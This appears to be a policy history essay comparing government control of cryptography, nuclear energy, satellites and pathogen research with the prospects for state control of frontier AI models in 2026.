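In November 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list of munitions to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Although the Commerce Department also promotes trade, the transfer at first changed who was in charge more than it changed what companies could sell. Clinton gave the Justice Department a say in licensing, and companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to add a way for police to recover the keys. He also wrote that exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad.

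The government then loosened the rules quickly. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. That September the government stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let them sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and asked only that people who published free source code notify it.

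### Why the government gave way

The court cases probably affected the timing. The White House announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein won on appeal. But that ruling never became final, and Junger had lost in the only court that had heard his case, so the government could have kept fighting.

Commercial pressure explains more of the relaxation. Studies put lost sales in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and by 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports. The companies' best argument was that encryption was already available abroad. A trade association counted 210 encryption products made abroad and 288 made in the United States. Foreign supply alone did not persuade officials, and Clinton explicitly set it aside in 1996. It mattered mainly because American companies were losing sales and complained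 to Congress.

The government was also divided. The NSA wanted strong encryption for American systems and weak encryption for everyone it spied on, while the FBI worried that encryption would hinder its wiretaps at home. Several members of Congress sided with industry and privacy groups.

The most thorough independent review was the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee led by Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state. The committee found that export controls had weakened encryption inside the United States and recommended wide commercial use. Most of its members had received classified briefings, so officials could not easily argue that secret information would have changed their minds. But Clinton's order, issued only months later, adopted little of the advice. The report probably made it easier to relax the rules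 later without forcing anyone to do so.

The government had reasons to value the controls. The FBI told Dam's committee that they may have slowed the spread of encryption, and the NSA may have considered extra years of readable foreign messages worth the lost sales. Many companies did sell weaker products for years, so the phrase "export controls that didn't stop anyone" in *From PGP to Mythos* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) is true of PGP but not of those companies.

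### Hidden weaknesses and Britain's order to Apple

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency had been secretly weakening commercial encryption. The clearest case was a random number generator that the government's standards body had approved in 2006. Encryption keys must be unpredictable, but anyone who knew a secret number behind this generator's design could predict its output and work out the keys. Two Microsoft researchers had warned in 2007 that such a back door was possible. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The standards body withdrew the generator.

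Companies had won the public argument in 2000, but the NSA was still pursuing the same goal covertly. The disclosures damaged the agency's relations with industry. Some American firms reported losing foreign customers. Apple, Google and WhatsApp extended their encryption, which led to conflicts such as the FBI's 2016 case against Apple.

Britain reopened the conflict in January 2025 by secretly ordering Apple to keep the ability to read data that customers store on iCloud. Companies may not reveal that they have received such orders, but the Washington Post reported this one on 7 February, according to FIPR (2025), a British group that studies internet policy. The order threatened Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys on customers' devices, where Apple cannot reach them. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain in February. Computer Weekly reported that a later court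 document indicated the order covered iCloud users worldwide.

That reach provoked Washington, and Trump compared the order to something "you hear about with China". In August 2025 American officials announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. But by October Britain had issued a new order, reportedly limited to British users, which EFF (2025) considered no better. Apple's first legal challenge ended without a ruling on whether such orders are lawful, and in August 2026 the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) announced that Apple had brought a second.

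On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases, confirmed that the order existed. The government had argued that admitting this would damage national security. The judges replied that confirmation would tell adversaries nothing they could not find elsewhere (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). In the first half of 2027, the tribunal will consider whether the order is lawful.

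The government argues that a judge can already authorise the police to enter a suspect's home or open a parcel, and that a company should not be able to put online evidence beyond their reach. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues that Britain may not order interception abroad and that the law does not let ministers decide which security features a company offers. Another objection is practical: criminals and foreign spies could exploit any access built for the police.

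In late November, British customers still could not use Apple's Advanced Data Protection setting. Without it, Apple holds the keys to most iCloud data and can hand the data over under a warrant. The British government therefore got much of what it wanted, although Apple says it has never built a back door.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Cryptography in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 | Effect on government control of AI |
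|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Hundreds of firms, academics and hobbyists | A handful of companies | Easier |
| Hardware | An ordinary computer | Huge data centres with scarce chips | Easier |
| Distribution | Copies on users' own machines | Leading American models stay on company servers | Easier, unless someone leaks or publishes a model |
| Commercial use | Growing with online trade | Already built into many firms' products | Harder, because restrictions hurt many customers |
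| Foreign supply | Comparable products from many countries | Chinese models estimated to be three to eight months behind | Harder once rivals catch up |

*When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by ISACA, an association of technology auditors, takes the history of cryptography as a sign that current controls on AI are unlikely to last. The history supports that view for models that anyone can download. Once PGP was abroad, prosecuting its author could not bring it back, and a published AI model would be just as hard to recall. But Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer within hours of receiving a letter, whereas no official in the 1990s could have had encryption software shut off that way.

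Another difference is that encryption mainly protects its users and endangers the state through what it hides, while an AI model can carry out an attack itself. Critics of encryption controls could show that weaker products made Americans less safe, but critics of AI controls have to show that a model helps defenders more than attackers.

The Bernstein and Junger cases offer AI developers limited help. Both concerned source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read. No one can read a model's weights that way, and a company that answers questions from its own servers is not publishing the model. A developer that released its weights openly would have a better free speech argument, though a court might still accept that the danger justified a restriction.

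The voluntary review of the 1980s is also hard to copy. As Wallerstein explains, the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. AI research is far larger, and the government relies on developers for much of what it knows about new models. Reviewing finished models from a few companies is more practical than reviewing every paper, but officials would still need enough expertise to judge the models.

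Leung predicted in 2019 that the US government would use export controls to limit the spread of AI and would press AI firms harder to serve national defence. She also expected some firms to cooperate willingly and researchers to lose influence. The events of 2026 fit most of this. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon drone project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. By 2025 Google was again supplying AI to the Pentagon. Her expectation that legislation would increasingly constrain developers has held up less well at the federal level, where officials have relied on old laws and informal requests.

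## Nuclear energy, satellites and pathogen research

The US government gave up most of its controls on encryption once American companies were losing sales abroad and free encryption software had spread. It has kept far more control over nuclear energy. It tightened control of commercial satellites in 1999 and loosened it in 2014, and it has governed research on dangerous pathogens largely by deciding what to fund.

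### Physicists who censored themselves

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists. In the 1930s Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised that if an atom released two particles when struck by one, it could start a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, Szilard, by then in New York, tried to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing work that could lead to a bomb.

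*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews. Szilard's group proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Friendly laboratories would meanwhile share the manuscripts. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with the majority. Leading British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal also supported the plan, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris turned it down in April 1939.

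The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes Joliot's refusal to one letter that an American journal had already published. Weart found more reasons. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose promoters seemed to be two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and his team could lose research money if others published first. His next paper, on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments.

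Each laboratory would have lost by withholding its results while the others published, so the plan required them all to trust one another. AI developers who call for a slowdown face the same problem.

The US government showed little interest in secrecy at first. When Szilard raised it with the official uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission. The committee withheld the sensitive ones and planned to publish them later with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit.

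Physicists kept at least one important secret through self-censorship. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. But two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium that June, and British scientists protested. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how a Soviet physicist concluded that such work was now secret because American journals had stopped printing it.

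### From a civilian bill to a state monopoly

The Army took over the bomb project in 1942, and by the end of the war the government owned nearly everything in the nuclear field. Congress then had to decide who would run it. The Army helped draft the May–Johnson bill, which many of the project's scientists opposed because they thought it would keep research under military control. President Truman withdrew his support, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that would put civilians in charge. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought McMahon's bill was too weak on security, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, a federal nuclear plant in Tennessee.

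McMahon's bill became much stricter on its way through Congress. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on a nuclear history blog, records that senators added a secrecy clause and a formal role for the military in April. In June, House members added compulsory FBI checks on anyone with access to secret data. The scientists got their civilian commission, but also much of the secrecy they had opposed.

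The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, passed by Congress, made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the United States and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Private owners received compensation, and anyone who invented something useful for making such material had to report it. The Act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered nuclear weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. This information was secret from the moment someone thought of it, unless the commission released it. Anyone who disclosed it to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

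Nuclear energy is the clearest American example of the state taking over a strategic technology, but the government took little from private business because it had paid for the industry. A government that nationalized a frontier AI developer today would have to take the company from its investors and keep its staff from leaving.

The Act also barred the commission from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. That shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and Congress allowed close cooperation again in 1958. American secrecy had only delayed the British bomb, and it had given Britain a reason to depend less on the United States.

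### Private reactors and an agency with two jobs

The state monopoly on reactors lasted eight years. According to Walker's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2000), Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954 mostly because it feared falling behind. Britain was making progress, and the Soviet Union might win over other countries by offering them nuclear power first. One atomic energy commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". Officials also wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. Nuclear power's security status thus helped to end the state monopoly, which fits the pattern suggested earlier of governments relaxing the rules for their own companies when they fear a rival's lead.

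Electricity companies were less eager than officials about nuclear power because they expected high costs, no quick profits and some chance of a disaster. The commission offered them research, subsidies and seven years' free use of nuclear fuel, which the government still owned. By August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for reactors. In 1957 Congress limited what companies would have to pay after an accident, and in 1964 it let them own their fuel.

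The 1954 law made the commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, said in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" was the great hazard. A year later, a group of companies applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's own expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it would be safe there. The commission granted a construction permit anyway, which shows how it resolved uncertainty when it also wanted the industry to grow. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without injuring anyone. A metal plate that the designers had added as a safety measure had come loose, so the accident doesn't show that the advisers' original doubts were right.

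Critics attacked the Atomic Energy Commission's safety rules throughout the 1960s, and by 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate its jobs of promoting and regulating the industry, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. That October, President Ford signed a law splitting the commission into two agencies (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). One regulated safety, and the other did research and development.

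The US Commerce Department has a similar conflict over AI. It promotes American exports, tests new models and can order a company to stop selling them.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The 1954 law kept the category of restricted data, and in 1979 the government used it to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote the article, said he had used only unclassified sources. The government argued that it could censor even public information if someone combined it in a way that created an immediate and irreparable danger.

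In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) agreed to block publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one. His main argument was that the United States could later correct a mistaken restriction on the press but could not undo a nuclear war.

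Officials could have defended the June 2026 order on Fable 5 in the same way. The argument is strong when the danger is likely as well as terrible. Without some estimate of likelihood, it would justify suppressing almost anything an official could connect to a catastrophe. Warren relied on sworn statements from experts, including the physicist Hans Bethe, but other experts disagreed.

The injunction lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, government physicists wrote to a senator listing published sources that gave away the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. After another paper published a private citizen's letter that also revealed the secret, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether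 the injunction was lawful.

An AI model can also assemble public facts into a dangerous answer, but outside nuclear weapons, the government has no comparable law that makes such an answer secret from the start.

### Satellites: munitions again, for 15 years

Private companies built America's commercial satellites, and from the late 1980s the government let some of them launch satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. In January 1995 a rocket carrying a Hughes-built satellite exploded, and in February 1996 another carrying a Loral-built satellite crashed. Both accidents killed people on the ground. Insurers wanted to know what had gone wrong, and engineers from the two companies helped investigate. Loral gave China a report on the second failure without the State Department's approval.

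This was a security matter because satellite rockets have much in common with ballistic missiles. In April 1998 the New York Times revealed that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. News reports also cited a secret Pentagon analysis that found the help had harmed national security, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports*. President Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for China two months earlier. Loral's chairman was a major donor to Clinton's party, which made the approval look worse, though a prosecutor found no evidence that the donations had influenced it.

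Congress acted before its main inquiry had finished. A law of 17 October 1998 moved all satellites from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to the State Department's list of munitions. The Cox Committee, which the House had set up to investigate technology transfers to China, finished its secret report the following January. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the government's claims. Hughes agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million jointly with Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite-making business in 2000. None of the companies faced criminal charges.

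Clinton had moved export controls on satellites to the Commerce Department in 1996, the same year he moved those on encryption. He later relaxed the encryption rules, but Congress reversed his decision on satellites. Members of Congress had a specific event to respond to, a suspected transfer to China, while the encryption debate had no comparable event.

The new controls took effect in March 1999. By 2003, no commercial satellites had been launched on Chinese rockets since 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sanctions over weapons proliferation also blocked satellite exports to China from September 2001, so the munitions rules were not the only cause of the halt.

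The cost to American companies is disputed. According to one study examined in CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, their share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The study argued that the munitions rules had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to develop their own industries. Breaking Defense reports a steeper fall, from about 70 percent to under 30 percent by 2008, but its figures are for "space commerce", which may include more than building satellites. It also cites an estimate from an industry association, whose members wanted looser rules, that American manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009.

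American manufacturers' share of satellite sales fell after 1999, but SpaceNews notes that the cause is difficult to establish. European manufacturers were improving, and orders dropped when the telecommunications boom ended. Researchers could compare sales to foreign customers with sales to American customers, which did not need an export licence. If the American share fell equally in both markets, the export rules were probably not the main reason.

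Congress had written the transfer into law, so no president could reverse it alone. In April 2012 the Defense and State departments recommended giving the decision back to the president, and a law signed on 2 January 2013 did so. Most commercial communications satellites, along with planetary rovers and some radiation-resistant chips, returned to the Commerce Department's rules on 10 November 2014, according to *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites*, but the ban on satellite exports to China remained in place.

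The government relaxed its encryption rules within about three years of moving them to the Commerce Department, but it took more than 15 years to undo the 1999 change to satellite rules. A law can protect AI developers from sudden orders, but if it is too strict, they may have to live with it for years.

### Pathogen research: from Asilomar to the anthrax letters

Biologists limited their own work before officials saw it as a security problem. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The group feared that someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder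 of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976. Congress considered making such rules law but never did, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines as the experiments proved safer than feared.

The biologists had several advantages over Szilard. They were asking for a short delay, most American laboratories relied on the same funder, and no war was imminent. The organisers of the Asilomar conference also left biological weapons off the agenda. The conference is therefore good evidence that scientists can cooperate to prevent accidents, but much weaker evidence of what they would do when governments see military value in the research.

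Biology became a security matter in autumn 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. Congress made it a crime to possess dangerous pathogens without a peaceful purpose, and a law of June 2002 required laboratories to register the most dangerous ones and submit their staff to FBI checks. Until then, the government had mainly regulated transfers of such pathogens between laboratories. The American Society for Microbiology also began screening papers for its journals in August 2002.

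The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the FBI's case. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the government, while many of the new rules applied to universities. The government also greatly increased spending on biodefence, so more people worked with dangerous pathogens.

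### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus could escape in an accident or that someone else could copy the work.

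That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but could not forbid publication, recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to a year. In March, after seeing revised versions, the board reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year.

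This was difficult partly because officials had no practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health agencies that needed them. Since 1985, American policy had called for classifying dangerous federally funded basic research and leaving the rest unrestricted, with little in between. The White House's secret testing framework for AI has an advantage here, because a developer can give a model to selected partners without publishing it.

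The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence. As with Fable 5, officials used an export law to control access to knowledge.

The Federation of American Scientists anticipated this kind of dispute in its brief for the *Progressive* case. According to Warren's ruling, the federation suggested that DNA research might one day reveal "means of destruction" that nobody should publish, and also raise policy questions that the public would need to discuss. The federation preferred a negotiated settlement to a court case. The flu dispute ended roughly that way, though critics of publication did not get what they wanted.

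### Funding pauses

In summer 2014 workers at US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and others found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH halted about 20 projects and later exempted roughly half. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

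A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an order the day before to replace it. His order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Trump's supporters blamed such research for the Covid-19 pandemic, though the origin of the virus was still disputed. In July the NIH reportedly told researchers on dozens of projects to stop work, including some who studied tuberculosis. The White House missed its early September deadline for the new policy.

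Funding gives the government quick and flexible control over universities, but much less over privately funded laboratories. In his order, Trump asked officials to plan for those laboratories separately. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so a freeze on research grants would barely affect them.

### The four histories compared

| | Cryptography | Nuclear energy | Satellites | Pathogen research |
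|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Companies, universities and individuals | The government, then also private reactor owners | Private companies | Universities, companies and government laboratories, often with public money |
| Trigger | Fear of losing access to foreign messages | The atomic bomb and Soviet spying | Suspected help for Chinese missiles | Anthrax letters, flu experiments and laboratory accidents |
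| Severity | Secrecy orders and export licences | State monopoly, with death as the highest penalty for disclosure | Munitions controls on all exports | Criminal penalties, FBI checks and funding pauses |
| Duration | From the 1970s to 2000 | Eight years for the reactor monopoly; weapons secrecy continues | 1999 to 2014 for most commercial satellites | Security checks since 2002; pauses in 2014–17 and from 2025 |
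| Reversal | Most export controls | Private reactors allowed, under licence | Most commercial satellites, but not exports to China | Publication allowed; first pause lifted, then a wider one imposed |

Commercial pressure helped loosen three of these regimes, though international rivalry mattered more for nuclear power. This pressure was weakest in pathogen research, where the controls most hurt academics, who had no large industry behind them. AI developers have far more money and political influence than academic virologists.

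The type of technology also affected how well governments could control it. A nuclear bomb requires rare material and a large industrial plant, which a government can guard even after the basic design is public, whereas encryption required only a computer. A frontier AI model is closer to the bomb while its developer keeps it on company servers, and closer to encryption once anyone can download it.

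Higgs's argument that governments keep some of their emergency powers fits nuclear secrecy and the pathogen rules best, and encryption worst.

### Is state control inevitable?

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that AI will follow the path of earlier strategic technologies such as nuclear energy, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. In his view, every dual-use technology that seriously alters state power has come under government authority "in national security applications", whoever invented it. On this view, the government's treatment of Anthropic was predictable.

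The claim is much easier to defend because it is limited to uses "in national security applications". Governments run armies and intelligence agencies, so they decide how those bodies use a technology. Grogan points out that the US government operates classified networks separate from the public internet, but a company can infer little from this about whether the state will control its other customers, its research or its products.

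If the claim means that the state ends up controlling the technology itself, these cases don't support it as a group. Nuclear weapons do, and nuclear power partly does, since private companies run reactors under close regulation. Governments did not regain control of strong encryption, and Grogan himself says it spread "beyond regulatory reach". Private companies own most commercial satellites. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service to support a Ukrainian attack near Crimea. The next year the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, becoming a customer rather than taking control of the company.

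Grogan also argues that open-weight models suit governments best, because no supplier can withdraw a model once an agency has its own copy. This is a good argument for open weights as a reliable supply, but everyone else can have a copy too, so the government can't control who uses the model. The 1946 Act gave the government that control over fissionable material by making it the only owner.

His claim is also hard to disprove. If a technology escapes state control, a defender can say it never mattered enough to state power. To avoid this, a researcher would have to decide which technologies count as strategic, and what counts as state control, before looking at what governments did.

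Four cases could not establish a law even if they all agreed. If half of all strategic technologies escaped state control, four chosen at random would still all end up under it one time in 16. These four are also a skewed sample, because they are famous for the severe controls the government imposed or the public fights it provoked, and all of them come mainly from one country. They also influenced one another, since several involve the same officials, laws and export lists. Less dramatic cases might show technologies escaping state control. In the 1990s, for example, the US government repeatedly raised the speed at which a computer needed an export licence, because ordinary machines kept passing the old limit.
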